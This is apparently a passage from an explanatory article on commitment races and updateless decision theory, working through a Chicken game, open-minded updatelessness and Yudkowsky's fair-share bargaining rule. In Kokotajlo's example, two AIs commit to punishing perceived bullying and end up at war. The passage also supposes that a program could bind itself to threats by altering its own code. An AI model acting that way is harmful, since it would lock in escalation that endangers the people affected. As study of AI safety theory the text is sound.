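One reader of a later post by Soto doubted that deterministic programs could race at all, since by calculating they only discover what they were always going to do. Soto answered that neither program knows this in advance. While it reasons, each is logically uncertain about its own output as well as the other's, and a race can start if it believes that the two are connected. Let $y_I$ be the probability that the other yields if the agent insists, and $y_Y$ the probability that it yields if the agent yields. Insisting is then better when

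$$4y_I > 1+2y_Y.$$

If the opponent foresees the agent's choice and makes the best reply, then $y_I=1$ and $y_Y=0$, so the agent gets 4 by insisting and 1 by yielding. If the opponent is an exact copy, then $y_I=0$ and $y_Y=1$, so the agent gets nothing by insisting and 3 by yielding. An agent therefore has a reason to fix its demand early if it expects to meet the first kind of opponent, but not if it expects to meet its copy.

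### Committing with a poor estimate

Suppose each agent fixes its demand early, when it assigns probability 0.6 to the other yielding, and treats the other's choice as independent of its own. Insisting seems to be worth 2.4 and yielding 2.2, so both commit to insisting and both get 0. If either had calculated further before committing, it could have discovered the other's demand and yielded, getting 1.

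| Early estimates that the other will yield | What they do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | Both insist | 0 and 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | The first insists, the second yields | 4 and 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | Both yield | 3 and 3 |

The two pessimists each expected only 1.8 but got 3, because each was wrong about the other in a way that happened to help them.

*The Commitment Races problem* points out that an agent makes many commitments at once when it becomes updateless. Since no real agent knows all of mathematics, it has to decide how long to study game theory and the outputs of other programs before becoming updateless. If others can follow its thoughts, it cannot bluff, and it is under constant pressure to commit before thinking longer. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking the larger part of a growing pot or letting it grow. Both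 do well if they wait, but each would like to take the money just before the other does. Similarly, both agents in a commitment race would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the other.

Commitments made with good intentions can still be dangerous. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash solution. The other judges demands by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. They meet years later and end up at war.

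The two rules can give very different divisions. Suppose A and B divide 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of their maximum, which is about 66.7 units for A and 33.3 for B. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 116.7 units.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that clever agents would foresee such a disaster. He replies that they may be pressured to commit early, before they are clever in the relevant ways. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answers that a program can bind itself much more firmly than a person can, just by altering its own code, and that fear for its reputation may restrain it less. He isn't certain that the problem is large. When he first learned about updatelessness, he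 resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he had been unable to commit himself to anything.

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposed that an agent could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the scheme might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. In the game above, the agents with estimates of 0.6 each commit without having simulated the other, and both still get 0.

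### Information against strategic ignorance

Soto argued in 2024 that sufficiently intelligent agents probably wouldn't escape these conflicts by being updateless, although some people expect them to. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can always respond to what it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said his argument didn't depend on such fear. An updateless agent has to decide in advance which of its actions will depend on which future information, and he argued that it can make this decision badly.

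The trade-off appears in the game if there are two kinds of opponent. A predictor foresees the agent's policy and makes the best reply to it. A stubborn opponent insists regardless of the policy. Suppose the agent sees the opponent's move before making its own, but can't tell which kind it faces.

| Policy | Payoff against a predictor | Payoff against a stubborn opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Insist whatever the other does | 4 | 0 |
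| Make the best reply to the other's move | 1 | 1 |

Using the information leaves the agent 1 better off against a stubborn opponent and 3 worse off against a predictor, which insists because it knows the agent will give in. If $c$ is the agent's early probability that the opponent is stubborn, using the information is worth 1 and ignoring it is worth $4(1-c)$, so ignoring it is better when $c$ is below three quarters.

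Soto is concerned that this probability comes from the agent's prior. If two agents both think stubborn opponents are rare, both will decide to insist whatever happens, and each will face the stubborn opponent it thought unlikely. Neither will correct its prior before deciding if it believes that thinking about the other would weaken its position. The question of how early a state to choose from arises here too, but with two agents, a sensible choice for one can be disastrous in combination with the other's.

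Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to find a way to cooperate without wasting anything. Soto replies that more intelligent agents find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to trick one another into giving up a little more. He compares this to Go, where a program can become good enough to beat any human, but beating a copy of itself doesn't get easier as it improves. He thinks it takes a further assumption to conclude that the ability to cooperate will outgrow the ability to trick. He allows that most real agents may have priors under which it seems safe to think about cooperation, in which case practical methods could work well even though no method works for every prior.

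### Updating on computations only

A commenter on Soto's post proposed an agent that is updateless about its observations but always acts on its latest mathematical beliefs. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it could still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that are common in practice. It would refuse to pay in logical counterfactual mugging, but the commenter doubted that such muggings were common. An agent that expected one could commit itself beforehand, for instance by building another agent.

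In the game, this agent calculates what its rival's program will do. If the program insists, the agent yields and gets 1, so it never knowingly brings about the outcome where both get 0. This is an advantage over the two agents that stopped calculating at 0.6. But a rival that foresees the calculation can safely insist and collect 4.

One of Soto's two objections was that philosophers have long doubted whether anyone can draw a sharp line between facts that reasoning alone could settle and facts about the world. He was willing to set this aside, and the commenter didn't see the difficulty, since an agent can tell its observation channel from its internal calculations.

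Soto's main objection was that some rivals might not follow the rule. If every agent acted on its latest calculations, none could benefit from having calculated less, and Soto said he would then follow the rule himself. But if some agents might commit before calculating, the others have to consider doing the same. Agents that start from different priors may make such commitments before their beliefs have converged. He agreed that counterfactual mugging as usually told would be rare, but thought that bargaining between several agents could produce equivalent situations. An agent that committed beforehand would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much, so the choice could again be a bad one.

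The commenter accepted the loss, preferring an agent that sometimes misses out to the problems of being updateless about logic. The case for this preference would be much stronger if the payoff for both insisting were −100 instead of 0, because the most a bully could take from the agent would still be the difference between 4 and 1. The rule of acting on the latest beliefs is less helpful when both agents follow it, because each then tries to calculate what the other will do while the other is doing the same, and the rule doesn't determine which of them should yield.

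### Open-minded updatelessness

An early commitment can also be bad because the agent hadn't thought of some possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, Center on Long-Term Risk) describes an agent that, when it discovers such a possibility, forms a new prior and follows the policy that it should have chosen at the start according to that prior.

Their example is a Chicken game between Alice and a predictor that moves first. Alice has never considered that a predictor might be "crazy" and insist whatever her policy is. She plans to always insist, and is certain that the predictor will foresee this and yield. She realizes that the predictor might be crazy only after it insists.

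Suppose Alice decides she should have given a crazy predictor a probability of 0.8 from the start. With these payoffs, always insisting would have averaged $0.2\times4=0.8$, while giving way to predictors that insist would have given her 1. An open-minded Alice gives way and gets 1, while a closed-minded Alice keeps to her original plan and gets 0 if the predictor is crazy.

Her open-mindedness also makes her exploitable. A normal predictor can foresee that insisting will make her think of crazy predictors and change her mind, so it insists. She then gets 1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 4. Macé and his co-authors also define a version that refuses to revise its policy whenever doing so would make it exploitable. In this game, that version keeps insisting and averages 0.8. They prefer the exploitable version because its policy is best by Alice's revised prior, even counting the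 times when a normal predictor exploits her.

If Alice thinks the probability that the predictor is crazy is only one half, always insisting gets her 2 on average and is still her best policy. She therefore keeps insisting even after the predictor has insisted. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and yielded, so this one must be crazy, and she gets 0. In the original example, she loses 10 in a collision and 1 by giving way, so she gives way whenever the probability of a crazy predictor is above one tenth.

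The result depends heavily on how Alice sets the new probability, which *Open-minded updatelessness* leaves to a separate theory. One candidate, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the agent's old probabilities the same. It doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and critics point out that a new idea can itself be evidence about the old ones.

Open-mindedness of this kind doesn't help the two agents that start at 0.6. Each already assigns a probability of 0.4 to the other insisting, so both have considered that possibility but estimated it badly, and the definition doesn't require them to revise a bad estimate. The wiki entry *Open-minded updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, uses the term more broadly for methods that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. Such a method could lower the 0.6, but it would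 need a rule for which changes to allow, and rivals would try to exploit that rule.

An open-minded agent may also want to close its mind. Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons. Staying open may take more computation, it may lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't endorse now, or others may respond better to a fixed policy. Closing its mind for the last reason could restart the commitment race, because a fixed policy may be easier for others to simulate and so make a more effective commitment.

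### Refusing more than a fair share

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes a different remedy, which keeps the commitment but changes its content. An agent should accept less than it considers fair only if the other side also gets less than its fair share.

His example is a prisoner's dilemma played for four rounds. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Cooperating throughout gives each player 12, which the agent considers fair, and defecting throughout gives each 8. The opponent offers to cooperate in only three rounds while the agent cooperates in all four, which would give the agent 9 and the opponent 14. The agent would get more by accepting than by defecting throughout, but an agent known to accept this offer would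 never get a better one, so it should refuse.

Suppose the opponent honestly believes that 11 for the agent and 13 for itself is fair. The agent shouldn't accept this either, because others would then have a reason to adopt similar beliefs. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent. The opponent then gets less than the 12 it would have had under the agent's standard, so it gains nothing by holding a different standard. The opponent can accept for the same reason, because the agent gets less than the 11 it would have had under the opponent's standard. Some value is lost, but both get more than 8.

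In the comments, Armstrong suggested losing less by giving each player what the *other* considers its fair share, here 11 for the agent and 12 for the opponent. A reader objected that the opponent would then get 12 however little it thought the agent deserved, so it could harm the agent without losing anything itself. Under Yudkowsky's rule, each step away from the agent's standard of fairness also reduces the opponent's payoff. The reader thought that if both players know each other's decision procedures well, the reductions could shrink towards zero and the result would approach Armstrong's.

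Chicken has no intermediate bargains, but the agent can refuse at random, as Yudkowsky later suggested doing when someone demands 6 dollars out of 10 and 5 would be fair. Suppose the agent considers 3 each fair. It yields to an opponent who yields, and yields to one who insists with probability just under three quarters, so insisting earns the opponent just under $\tfrac34\times4=3$ on average. An opponent that responds to incentives will then yield, and both get 3. Against an opponent that insists regardless, the agent averages about 0.75. That is a quarter of a point less than it would get by always yielding, but its policy removes the incentive to insist. Committing earlier doesn't help the opponent, because the agent responds the same way no matter when the opponent commits.

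How far below 3 the insister's reward must fall depends on who else is around. Suppose 95 per cent of agents follow this policy and 5 per cent always give in to someone who insists. If the fair agents let an insister expect $3-d$, insisting is worth

$$0.05\times4+0.95\,(3-d)=3.05-0.95d,$$

compared with 3 for yielding. Insisting therefore pays unless $d$ is above about 0.053, which means yielding to insisters slightly less than 74 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky had made the same point in general terms. If fair agents don't impose a large enough loss, a few exploitable agents are enough to give everyone else a reason to shift their idea of what is fair.

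The policy works for the pair with early estimates of 0.6 only if both adopt it instead of insisting outright, and agree that 3 each is fair. If each thinks a fair division gives it 4 and the other 1, neither will let the other get more than 1 on average. With a shared lottery, they could both yield one time in three and both insist otherwise, for an average of 1 each. Without one, they may get nothing. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the rule by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. But Yudkowsky's rule takes the standard of fairness as given, and the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example conflict because their standards differ.

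In the discussion of commitment races, Yudkowsky argued that the races trap only agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Kokotajlo agreed that properly rational agents would probably refuse to give in to commitments, but he wasn't confident that the first powerful AIs would be that rational. Another reader, who had worked on the problem since 2009, didn't know how to extend the reasoning from one game to a general decision theory. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no derivation from first principles either, and said he was describing properties a solution would need.

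Another objection is that a bully can reason in the same way as a fair agent. It may decide that any compromise would weaken its bargaining position, and commit to insisting on its demand even against opponents who refuse. Kokotajlo replied that such a bully gains nothing and so hasn't exploited anyone, though he granted that it can still do a great deal of harm. If nine opponents in ten were stubborn and the rest were predictors, the fair-share policy would average about $0.1\times3+0.9\times0.75=0.975$, slightly less than the 1 that an agent gets by always giving in.
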